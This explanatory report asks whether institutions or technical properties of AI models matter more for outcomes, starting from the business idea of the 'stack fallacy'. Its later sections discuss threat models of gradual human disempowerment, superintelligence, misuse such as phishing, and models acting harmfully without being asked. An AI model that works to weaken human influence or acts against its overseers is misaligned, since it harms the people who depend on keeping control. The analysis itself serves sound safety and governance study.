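# The Stack Fallacy and AI: Do Institutions or Technical Properties Matter More for Outcomes?

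## The stack fallacy in computing and its extension to AI

The stack fallacy is the mistaken belief that building the layer above one's own in a technology stack is trivial. Anshu Sharma, a venture capitalist at Storm Ventures who had earlier worked at Oracle and Salesforce, coined the name in a January 2016 essay, *Why Big Companies Keep Failing: The Stack Fallacy*. He wanted to explain why firms with money and good engineers so often fail in markets next to their own.

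Applied to AI, the stack fallacy is the charge that people who build models underrate the users, organisations, markets and laws through which a model has its effects. This charge is part of a dispute about whether the outcomes of AI depend more on the technical properties of the systems or on the institutions that use and govern them. An institution here is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a firm, a regulator, a professional standard or a court. Much of the dispute concerns three questions that are easily confused: whether a layer is hard to get right, whether it is necessary, and how much of the outcome it explains.

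### Layers from the chip to the court

A stack is a set of technologies in layers, each resting on the one below it. For example, a program that drafts a hospital's discharge letters has chips at the bottom, which do arithmetic. The chips run a trained model, a file of billions of numbers (its weights) that a computer uses to turn one text into another. Ordinary software fetches the patient's record, passes it to the model with instructions, checks the form of the output and shows the doctor a draft. Each layer uses the one below through a narrow interface, so the programmer who writes the letter tool doesn't need to know how a chip multiplies. Christopher Mims, a Wall Street Journal columnist who took up Sharma's idea in *Why Big Companies Keep Getting Disrupted* (2016), described the stack as a layer cake and included even the electricity grid. Blumenthal (2016), who disliked the column,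 compared this picture to the OSI model, a standard scheme that divides network communication into layers from the physical connection up to the application.

People divide the AI stack into different layers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, described AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips and computing infrastructure, cloud data centres, models and applications (NVIDIA, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*). *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI as a shared resource, has layers for data, compute and models. It adds a layer beside the model layer for benchmarks, leaderboards and documentation standards because, it argues, these determine what counts as progress.

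After the application drafts a letter for the hospital, a doctor reads or skims it. The hospital decides how many minutes she has for each letter and whether a second person checks the doses. Insurers pay for some kinds of care and refuse others, a regulator decides whether the program counts as a medical device, and a court decides who pays when a wrong dose harms somebody. The technical layers are the chips, the trained model and the software around it. The socio-technical layers are the users, work routines, organisations, markets and laws through which the model has its effects.

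"Above" has a slightly different meaning for socio-technical layers, which are higher only in the sense that they are closer to the final effect on people. A model cannot run without chips, but hospitals and courts are far older than language models and would continue without them. Law also applies directly to the bottom of the stack, as when the United States restricts who may buy advanced chips.

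### Sharma's argument

Sharma illustrates the definition with an academic joke. Mathematicians can describe the natural world in mathematical terms, so they may come to see physics as just applied mathematics. Physicists do write their theories in mathematics, but knowing mathematics is not enough to know which equations describe the actual world. Sharma sees the same mistake in business. In a line that Mims quotes, he says that Oracle, which made databases, saw Salesforce's program for managing customer relations as just a "hosted database app". Oracle spent millions on a competing product but could not beat Salesforce.

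His other cases follow the same pattern. In the 1990s Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, saw the German company SAP earn enormous sums from software that runs a firm's purchasing, stock and accounts. To a database company, this software looked like tables and workflows. Oracle spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the market with mixed results, and eventually established itself by acquiring PeopleSoft and Siebel. VMware was a leader in virtual machines, which let one physical computer behave as many, but it could not catch up with Amazon's dominant business of renting them over the internet. Google expanded from search to social networking with Google+, which it closed to consumers in 2019.

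Apple had an easier time designing its own processors, a layer below its phones, than building Apple Maps, a layer above them.

Sharma explains the difference between moving up and down the stack by who is whose customer. *Customer needs up and down the technology stack* (2016), a blog post about the essay, picks out the central passage, which says that a company is a natural customer of the layers below it. Apple knew what it wanted from a future microprocessor; it lacked the skill to make one, but a firm can hire or buy technical skill. A company has no such knowledge of the layers above it. Database engineers know almost nothing about what a supply-chain manager needs, and Sharma thinks a deep understanding of a market is very hard to buy. Mims calls this understanding "firsthand empathy" for the customer. The blog post also includes a rule of thumb from a reader, Peter Matthaei, that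 whatever your company uses is down the stack and whatever other companies can build with your product is up.

The argument combines a mechanism and a generalisation, and one could be true without the other. The mechanism is that knowledge of what users want transfers poorly from a lower layer to a higher one. The generalisation is that moves up the stack fail more often than moves down.

### The cases as evidence

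Testing the generalisation would require counting the successes and failures among both moves up the stack and moves down it. Neither Sharma nor Mims gives such a count. They chose their cases after the outcomes were known, and mostly chose upward failures and downward successes. Many new products fail whatever their direction, so it would be easy to list failed upward moves even if direction made no difference.

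The missing cases, companies that moved up the stack successfully, are easy to find. A year before Sharma, Dixon (2015) argued in *The Full-Stack Startup* that the promising new companies were those building a complete product from end to end. His model was Apple, which designs its own chips, phones, operating system and apps. Dixon is an investor with start-ups to promote, but his description of Apple is accurate, and it includes several layers above the hardware with which Apple began. Microsoft sold the operating system MS-DOS from 1981, released a word processor for it two years later, and dominated office software by the 1990s. Nvidia, a chip company, owes its position partly to CUDA, the software layer that programmers use to run code on its chips. Huang marked twenty years of CUDA in a keynote recorded in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026).

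Downward moves fail as well. Oracle bought the server maker Sun Microsystems in 2010, and its hardware sales shrank in the following years.

Samsung, one of the examples Mims added himself, is a poor one. He presents it as a maker of components for Apple that tried to move up into phones and foundered. But Samsung had sold mobile phones since 1988, nearly two decades before the iPhone, and it shipped more smartphones than any other company in the year of his column.

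A fallacy is also a mistaken belief, and a failed product does not show what its makers believed. Google put great effort into Google+, and Oracle spent hundreds of millions on business software, which suggests that neither considered the task trivial. Other explanations fit at least as well. For example, a social network is worth joining only if one's friends are already there, so a late entrant would have struggled against Facebook however well it understood users.

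Mims recognized that a sweeping hypothesis needs predictive power, and he predicted that Uber was more likely to succeed at making cars than General Motors was at running a ride-sharing service like Uber's. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without having put a car of its own into production. General Motors closed its car-sharing service, Maven, the same year, and in 2024 stopped funding the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise. Since both companies failed, the outcomes don't settle whether Mims was right. He also thought that Apple's attempt at an electric car might succeed, as an upward move by a company that tests its products with unusual care, but Apple gave up the project in 2024.

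That last forecast points to a weakness in the theory. Mims allows that the fallacy is not a law of nature and that a company can escape it by acquiring real empathy for the customer. Blumenthal, who took the column to mean that companies can invent only at their own layer or below, was attacking a stronger claim. But if we infer empathy from success up the stack and a lack of it from failure, no result can count against the theory. Testing it would require measuring empathy beforehand. The term's meaning also broadened quickly. Two months after the essay, *This VC says Dropbox's recent moves show why big companies often fail* (Kim, 2016) reported that Sharma had used the term to criticize the file-storage company Dropbox, and defined it as the tendency of successful companies to overvalue what they know and misjudge what to build next. Under that definition, the layers add nothing to the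 explanation, since people underestimate most jobs they have never done.

Companies can also move up the stack without believing it will be easy. Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 models in late 2025 with their weights, training data and recipes. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) says Nvidia made the move to keep demand for its hardware high and to hold off rival custom chips. AI developers are moving into applications in search of profit, as *Up the Stack* and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describe.

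Sharma's mechanism remains plausible. People who build a component may learn little about the work of those who depend on it, and an outsider can check whether this is true in each case. But Sharma's examples are the only support for the idea as a statistical claim about companies.

### The AI version and two rival claims

The companies Sharma described supposedly believed that they could easily build the layer above them. Model developers do not usually try to build hospitals or courts, so the AI version of the fallacy is instead the belief that the layers above will work well on their own once the model is good enough. This applies especially to alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. A person commits the fallacy by assuming that an aligned model will produce good outcomes regardless of which firm deploys it or which laws apply. Surveys could show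 whether many researchers assume this.

The term "stack fallacy" comes from business writing, and writers on AI safety and governance usually make the argument without using it. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment* calls alignment an inadequate way to think about safety because AI, like all technology, is "both technical and social". In a talk on *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked his colleagues for much more technical work in support of governance. He pointed to climate change, which the world has not solved despite roughly forty years of scientific agreement. The comparison illustrates that knowledge at one layer does not produce action at another, but it is a weaker parallel for AI safety, which, as Krueger says, does not yet have a scientific consensus.

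The institutional claim is that socio-technical layers matter more for AI outcomes than model properties do. A model property is something true of a trained model across many uses, such as a capability, a tendency to exceed instructions, or whether its weights are public. The competing technical-limits claim is that technical properties determine the range of outcomes institutions can reach. For example, a hospital with excellent procedures cannot get a model to do something beyond its capabilities, and a regulator cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

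The two claims could both be true, because technical properties might set wide limits on outcomes while institutions determine nearly everything within those limits.

Published statements on both sides tend to make weaker claims than the positions they are used to support. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models* argues that technical safety alone cannot prevent harm where deployers lack training or the public has no way to challenge automated decisions. This implies that institutions are necessary, but not that they matter more than the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes supporters of "model-centric" governance, who want testing, safeguards on inputs and outputs, and limits on access to weights. They argue that action at the training and release stages can reduce the risks of later uses, which could be true even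 if the later stages matter more.

### Why "harder" does not mean "more important"

Sharma's definition compares how hard a layer is to build with how hard it looks to people working on the layer below. It implies that the upper layer is far from trivial, but not that it is harder to build than the lower one. For the institutional claim to hold, differences in the upper layers must account for more of what happens than differences in the lower layers, which the definition does not address.

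His own cases show that an upper layer can be very hard to build even when the company's fortunes hardly depend on it. Apple Maps was so poor at its release in 2012 that Apple's chief executive apologised for it, but customers kept buying iPhones. Easy things can also matter a great deal. Fastening a seat belt takes a second, and in many crashes it determines whether the driver lives.

A layer can be necessary for an outcome without explaining why outcomes differ. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to have your cake and eat it* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "every successful application pulls on every layer beneath it", down to the power plant. He is right, but if two hospitals on the same grid differ in how many wrong doses reach their patients, electricity doesn't explain the difference. In his 2026 keynote, Huang also called applications the most important layer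 because they will make the industry take off. The two remarks are consistent, since the first is about what an application requires and the second is about what creates demand.

How much a layer explains depends on what varies among the cases compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model puts 100 wrong doses into every thousand letters, a strong one puts in 10, and a careful review by a second person catches four in five. Without review, 100 errors reach patients with the weak model and 10 with the strong one; with review, 20 and 2 do. The institution appears to explain everything if all the hospitals compared use the weak model, because only review differs, and the model appears to explain everything if they all skip review. Review prevents 80 errors with the weak model but only 8 with the strong one, which is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one layer depends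 on the state of another. A statement that one layer "matters more" is therefore incomplete without specifying which models and hospitals are being compared.

The same consideration limits Sharma's view, with which Mims ends his column, that the fundamental question in any market is "Who understands the user better?" This view concerns rivals who can all build a working product, though it sounds like a claim about importance. Technology varies little among these rivals, so knowledge of the user is more likely to decide which one wins. The comparison leaves out firms that could not build the product.

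### The model as a part bought to order

Sharma's explanation can also lead to the opposite error. If a firm knows what it wants from the layer below and can buy the skill to make it, people who work above the model may treat the model as a finished tool that can be made to any specification. This is roughly true of chips. Apple could specify the speed and power consumption it wanted and measure whether it got them. A hospital can also write into a contract that the model must never invent a dose, but no developer has a procedure that guarantees the model will comply.

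Two practitioners described the difficulty in 2024. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, observed that a language model delivers a chatbot, which looks like a product but is not one. He argued that its answers are wrong often enough, and in ways hard enough to manage, that somebody must build a good deal of dedicated product around it. This agrees with Sharma, but Evans added that even then it was not clear how useful the result would be. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, built a small AI tool and found that the first 90 per cent of such a product came very fast. The last 10 per cent, which is usually the part that matters, felt harder than in normal engineering because of the black box in the middle. He wondered whether some kinds of AI product were "doomed to mediocrity", but granted that he might simply be unfamiliar with the technology. These are impressions, and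 models have improved greatly since, but they describe a kind of obstacle that a builder of the upper layer cannot remove by knowing the user better.

Policymakers can make a related mistake. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) borrows the term "nirvana approach" from economics to describe comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one and treating any gap as proof that the real one is inefficient. The paper finds this in various proposals for governing AI. A rule that assumes an error-free model would be an example. The paper itself illustrates the mistake with "algorithm aversion", people's willingness to accept a worse decision from a human over a better one from an algorithm. A regulator who thinks this way misjudges the institutional alternative as well as the model, because human decision-makers make errors too.

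### Whether effects belong to layers at all

The report has so far assumed that we can tell which layer an effect comes from. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) doubt that critics of AI have been entitled to make such claims. Writing as humanities scholars about their own field, they describe a habit they call the "stack casuistry", using "casuistry" to mean improperly stretching a general theory over particular instances. A critic types something into a system, gets an offensive or absurd answer, and concludes that the algorithm has a structural fault. Offert and Dhaliwal think this reasoning assumes that an input passes through a computation to an output, and that the system is a linear stack of units, like Jenga blocks, so that poking one brings down the whole tower. Their prominent example is Safiya Umoja Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression*.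 They accept that the harms Noble describes are structural and widespread, but dispute that an encounter with the system can establish this.

Offert and Dhaliwal give two reasons. First, the method works only for deterministic systems, which return the same output for the same input whoever asks. Language models are probabilistic, and websites constantly run A/B tests that show visitors different versions of a page, so a critic who tries again may be dealing with a different system. Second, the stack that critics have in mind is out of date. They suggest thinking of "pipelines" instead, in which data flow into training, the resulting weights feed further models, and a single answer may draw on several models and databases in many steps.

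The first reason is a sound objection to drawing conclusions from a single example, but it does not rule out attributing effects to individual components, because a random process still has stable frequencies. One can run the hospital's letter program a thousand times with each of two models, keep the software and the records the same, and compare the error rates. Offert and Dhaliwal themselves ask for a probabilistic form of critique. A pipeline is a better description of the traffic between components than a tower of blocks, but engineers can also replace a pipeline's sections one at a time.

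The objection is stronger for social effects that have no single place of origin. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a proposal for putting AI under shared and decentralised control, adopts Huang's five technical layers and finds that concerns do not match them one to one. Economic justice spans several layers, and infrastructure alone touches several concerns. If the hospital's letters serve some patients worse than others, the training text, the instructions that the software adds, decades of uneven record-keeping and the time a doctor has for each patient may all contribute and make one another worse. Dividing the blame among layers by percentages would then be as arbitrary as dividing a rectangle's area between its length and width.

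Offert and Dhaliwal do not reject the stack. They grant that it has yielded remarkable results in criticism, and that stacks made the present world and perhaps sustain it. The layers remain useful for identifying who makes, owns and regulates each part, and for choosing which part to change in an experiment while the rest stays fixed.

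## Arguments that institutions matter more than model properties

Defenders of the institutional claim often describe a model that does exactly what its developer or user wanted, then show how harm could still follow. They rarely measure one layer against another. In the five arguments that take this approach, the source of harm varies widely, from an email attachment to a state's tax base.

### Context outside the model

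In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The essay disputes the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which seems so obvious to AI researchers that they rarely state it. Companies rely on this assumption when they pay people to attack a model before its release, a practice called red teaming, as do policymakers when they look for the amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

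The argument is that harm often depends on how somebody uses an output, and that the model usually has no information about the use because a person with bad intentions can leave it out of the request. If so, a model cannot refuse the harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a malicious page or file. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as ordinary emails between colleagues do every day. Only the linked page is malicious, and the fraudster does not need to show it to the model. A developer could prevent this use only by making the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work the same way whether a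 person or a model wrote the text.

The argument also covers deception without false statements. A propagandist could have a truthful model summarise real news stories and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had about fifty times the effect of false material, largely because many more people saw it.

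Some outputs, however, are harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, giving the example of AI-generated sexual abuse material depicting children, which they say a model should refuse to produce whoever asks. They had first listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. They added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes. The case for a blanket refusal then depends on how much legitimate use it would block, which is none for abuse material, a little for nudes and far too much for emails.

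Seen this way, their argument about biological weapons is less convincing. They say that to be sure a model could not help a bioterrorist, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. But a developer does not need to be sure, and refusing a narrow set of questions about making pathogens more dangerous might remove much of the risk with little disruption to biologists' work. They also say that the relevant information is already on the internet and that the laboratory work is the hard part. That was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and how much a model can help in a laboratory is itself a model property.

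Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A reader of AI Snake Oil raised the case of a model that does something malicious without being asked. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover this case, because missing context cannot explain the failure. They limit their claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents.

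One of their own proposals also depends on a model property, namely whether the weights are public. They expect misuse to be easier to detect afterwards, from an account's hundreds of requests, than by judging each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor accounts this way. But a person who downloads public weights can run the model at home, where no host keeps a record.

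### Accidents in which no part fails

The most developed institutional argument about accidents comes from system safety, an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, and not of its parts. Its best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who set out her theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behavior" (quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, 2016) and looks for such failures at every level from the equipment to the regulator. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she adds that most safety engineering tools are fifty to seventy years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete.

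Leveson treats each level as a controller that limits what the level below may do, receives reports of what happens there and adjusts in response. On this view, an accident can happen without any part breaking. Suppose a patient's kidneys have begun to fail, but the laboratory result has not yet reached the hospital's records. A model that drafts discharge letters correctly copies the patient's usual dose of a drug from the record. The software confirms that the dose is within the normal range, and a doctor with two minutes for each letter signs it. The patient takes too much of the drug, although every part met its specification. The hospital had not required anyone to check the dose against current kidney function, and had left no time to do so.

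In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), who works on sociotechnical AI systems at Delft University of Technology, applies this tradition to the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by 96 experts. He argues that the report confuses safety with reliability. Reliability is how consistently a part does what it should, so a developer can measure it on the model alone, but safety also depends on everything around the model. He also objects to the report's glossary, which defines a system as models together with components such as interfaces and content filters. This definition leaves out users, and therefore remedies such as training, work protocols and bans. He credits the report with recognising the need for system safety, though its executive summary leaves out the point.

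Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system used maliciously marginalises people more effectively than a poor one. Aviation can tolerate mistakes in weather models because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

Face recognition is a poor example of an accident because the harm is deliberate. The weather example supports the institutional claim better, since people and procedures compensate for a faulty component. They can do this because the errors are of a familiar kind and an independent measurement soon reveals them. A hospital that asks a model for a diagnosis may have no such measurement.

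Dobbe himself gives the best reply to the argument. He borrows Leveson's "curse of flexibility", the idea that software has no physical limits, so designs can grow until nobody understands what they should do. He considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers cannot explain how the large models work internally. He concludes that nobody can rule out unsafe outputs at the level of the model, that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler models. On this account, two model properties, generality and inscrutability, determine whether an organisation can make the system safe at all. System safety therefore doesn't rank one layer above another. Its designers start from what the whole system must never do and work out what each part must guarantee, so the design fails if any part can guarantee nothing.

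### Boundaries that leave people out

The nearest scholarly forerunner of the AI stack fallacy concerns fairness. A programmer describes a component by its inputs and outputs and ignores the rest, which computer scientists call abstraction. By the late 2010s many researchers were using this method to write mathematical definitions of fairness and to build models that satisfied them. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, called this a category error. Fairness, they argued, belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and not to the tools inside them. They described five traps:

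- In the framing trap, researchers model only a part of the system that is supposed to be fair.
- In the portability trap, people move a tool from one social setting to another in which its assumptions no longer hold.
- In the formalism trap, designers replace a contested idea such as fairness with a formula that cannot carry its full meaning.
- In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people who were there before it.
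- In the solutionism trap, designers never consider that the best solution may involve no technology.

The running example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. Judges see the score before deciding whom to detain, but they do not follow it consistently. If the tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, a judge who follows every recommendation for one group and half of them for the other will detain 20 of every 100 defendants from the first group and 10 of every 100 from the second. The designers' guarantee of equal treatment therefore holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions.

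The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score, illustrates the formalism trap. Journalists at ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for both. Both claims can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first group and 20 in the second will miss their hearings. The score flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 per cent of flags are correct, and the score flags 80 per cent of those who will miss a hearing. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who will attend in the first group (20 per cent) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent). A court cannot use mathematics to decide which of these rates should be equal across groups. Selbst and colleagues note that wrongly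 flagging a defendant keeps that person locked up, while wrongly passing a job applicant through a first screening makes a little extra work for the employer.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" traces the portability trap to the culture of computer science, which prizes code that works anywhere. It cites the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how anyone would meter and pay for the electricity. The case closely resembles that of Sharma's database engineers, who knew nothing about supply-chain managers. But Sharma's companies supposedly looked at the layer above and thought it easy, whereas the fairness researchers had defined their problem in a way that excluded that layer.

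*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) extends the five traps to research on AI safety and uses the phrase "sociotechnical stack". It finds that the field considered ripple effects only in a narrow, formal way. Research on self-driving cars, for example, had mostly treated the cars' effects on traffic and roads as more features to model, without asking whether such cars should dominate transport. The paper advises researchers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing.

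Engineers can reply that nobody can work without abstraction. Selbst and colleagues concede this, and add that drawing the boundary around everyone who affects a tool would remove the benefit of abstraction. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element within the boundary. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) observe that institutions depend on abstraction too. An employment office could not function if every department needed the full details of every case. But officials can evidently draw boundaries as badly as engineers. When de Troya and colleagues examined the tender for a job recommendation system for public employment services, they found mistaken simplifications that spread from one level to others, affecting the institution, the organisation and daily operations as well as the algorithm.

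How much the judge's response to the score changes the result is also an empirical question. If she always follows the score, the tool's properties determine the court's decisions, and if she never looks at it, they have no effect. The framing trap is a reason for researchers to observe the judge, but they can't use it to predict what they will find.

### Whose intentions an aligned system serves

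A designer could avoid all five traps and still build a tool for the wrong people. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that alignment can be sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe arises from complex effects across society as a whole and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both conditions will hold. He expects AI to spread, as transformative technologies have so far, and thinks some of its developers will then almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. An aligned system would do what those developers want. Progress on alignment could even add to the danger by speeding up development and making misuse more harmful.

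Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, where he thinks the equivalent of alignment is virtually solved. Reactors produce energy and bombs destroy cities when their operators want them to. Disasters at power plants are very rare, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He wants the AI safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness.

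The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that technology can work exactly as commanded and still be enormously dangerous. It is weaker evidence that institutions matter more than technical properties, because it assumes the engineers have already made the technology controllable. Once every bomb goes off only on command, improving the trigger can do little more to prevent a war. Nuclear institutions also owe some of their success to physics. Inspectors can limit the spread of weapons partly because enriching uranium takes large plants and rare equipment, while anyone with storage space can copy a file of model weights.

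Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, answered that solving it is still necessary. Another commenter on Casper's essay objected that systems far more capable than people would transform institutions, so today's coordination problems might last only a few decades. This objection depends on AI becoming that capable and, as the commenter acknowledged, on people keeping control of it.

An AI system aligned with its organisation can do harm even if the organisation isn't malicious. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a social-media user's desire for meaningful connection is reduced to engagement in the recommender system, then to daily active users at the company and quarterly revenue in the market. A recommender that keeps the user scrolling compulsively is well aligned with the company but bad for the user. The paper describes these institutions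 as a stack, though it acknowledges that real ones don't form a strict hierarchy.

They find the same pattern in schools. Political pressure focuses attention on standardised test scores, parents and voters then argue about how to raise them, and nobody states the shared aim of educating creative or well-rounded citizens. Voters and regulators can correct such errors, but this takes years or decades, while technology changes quickly.

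Edelman and colleagues propose a partly technical remedy, which limits how far their argument can support the institutional claim. They want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time using "thick models of value", structured descriptions that would separate a lasting value, such as friendship, from an impulse or an addiction. Ordinary preference data cannot do this, because a record of clicks doesn't include the reasons for them. If such descriptions worked, changing the recommender would repair some of the harm. They admit that these descriptions are still mostly theoretical. A company would also have to choose the better recommender even if it lowered revenue, and no representation of values can guarantee that.

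### Institutions that stop needing people

All of these arguments assume that some person or organisation remains in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks power and there is no sudden jump in capability.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions such as governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need human labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff its offices cannot neglect them completely. The paper suggests that we overlook this second influence because we have never been without it.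 If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want. Drift in one institution then worsens drift in others, since economic power buys political influence and political influence brings more economic power. In the end, people might be unable to secure even what they need to survive.

The economic version of the argument draws on the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms therefore sell mostly to people, who get their money mainly by working. If machines do the work, people lose that income, and without unprecedented redistribution firms have less reason to produce what people need. This can happen without any firm intending it, because a company that insists on human decisions may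 lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich while directing a shrinking share of the economy, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

The political version of the argument is that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. States with large oil revenues offer a partial test. Several Gulf monarchies live on oil and give their citizens little say in government, which fits the argument, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is. Strong institutions can apparently survive even when the state has a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. However, Norway still needs its people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a state in the AI scenario would not.

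Critics can reply that aligned systems would also work for ordinary people. A citizen with a capable and loyal adviser might notice the loss of influence early, and millions of such citizens might organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make such resistance harder. Neither side has evidence about which would prevail. The scenario also depends on a technical premise, since institutions stop needing people only if AI becomes the better substitute in almost every kind of work.

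### From "not sufficient" to "more important"

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". The other four arguments support the same conclusion about aligned models, but no stronger one, because they show only that people still come to harm when institutions are weak. Whether institutions matter more also depends on what happens when models are misaligned and institutions are strong.

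Suppose that when both models and institutions are bad, the total harm is 100, and that repairing only the models would reduce it to 40. These numbers are invented for illustration. Aligned models would not be sufficient in this case, because much of the harm would remain. To compare the two repairs, we also need to know how much harm would remain if only the institutions were repaired. If strong institutions could reduce the harm to 20 while the models stayed misaligned, institutions would matter more in this comparison. If they could reduce it only to 90, because no regulator could contain such models, the models would matter more.

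The institutional claim therefore needs a further premise. One candidate is that strong institutions can keep the harm from badly behaved models low. Another is that models are, or soon will be, aligned well enough that most of the remaining differences in outcomes come from institutions.

Casper supplies the premise about models. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that we are more likely than not already "sufficiently good" at alignment. He infers this from the history of human conflict and engineering disasters, in which people who follow the best safety practices of their time rarely seem to cause catastrophes. But if careful reactor operators seldom have disasters, their practices work, and much of what makes them work is engineering. We can learn little from that record about a technology for which nobody may yet have found practices that work.

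Narayanan and Kapoor support the argument for institutions in the case of misuse, writing that defences "must primarily be located outside models". For example, an email scanner can stop a phishing message however the model behaves. The claim is plausible where an attack must pass through a point that defenders control, such as a mail server, but they do not extend it to a model that acts harmfully without being asked. Dobbe makes a similar argument using the example of weather forecasts, but he does not apply it to general-purpose models in many safety-critical settings, where he would rather not use them.

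In the rest of the five arguments, neither institutions nor model properties rank higher. Selbst and colleagues write that understanding hiring managers and job candidates is as important as understanding the software that screens applications. Edelman and colleagues want institutions and AI systems aligned together.

LaCroix (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calling value alignment "primarily socio-political". He borrows a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent. He argues that delegation to AI can go wrong because the system's objective is a poor stand-in for the real goal, because people cannot observe or verify what the system does, or because the people it affects want different things. Solving one of these problems does not guarantee solving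 another. But this shows only that the problems are distinct, and engineers can do a good deal about objectives and verification. To call alignment primarily political, he would need to show that conflicts between people cause more of the harm than the other two problems do.

Casper also told his critics that leading AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness warrants. This is a claim about where additional work should go, so it could be true even if alignment mattered more than institutions overall, provided that enough people were already working on alignment.

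## Arguments that technical properties limit what institutions can do

Readers' comments on Casper's essay contain much of the case that technical properties limit what institutions can do. In the most compact version, Byrnes wrote that humanity can avoid extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only if nobody ever builds it, or if researchers invent adequate practices for building it safely and everyone who builds it follows them.

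### Practices that somebody has to invent

Governments can do a lot to impose a ban or secure compliance, but they cannot enforce a practice that nobody has invented. If the research fails, a ban is their only remaining option.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 50 per cent chance of finding adequate practices, and that developers would have a 40 per cent chance of following them. Without a ban on superintelligence, the chance of a safe outcome is 20 per cent. A stronger regulator who raised compliance to 80 per cent would double that to 40 per cent. If the researchers had no chance of success, the same regulator would not improve the odds. Perfect practices would also be useless if nobody followed them. Byrnes's argument therefore implies that both technical and institutional work are necessary unless nobody builds superintelligence, but it doesn't show which matters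 more.

Byrnes compares AI to research on dangerous viruses. Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 to 4 (the strictest), and he complains that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2. He doesn't conclude from this that inventing level 4 was a waste of time. He wants one group of people to make level-4 technology cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to adopt it, a third to argue against doing such research at all, and a fourth to stop bioterrorists.

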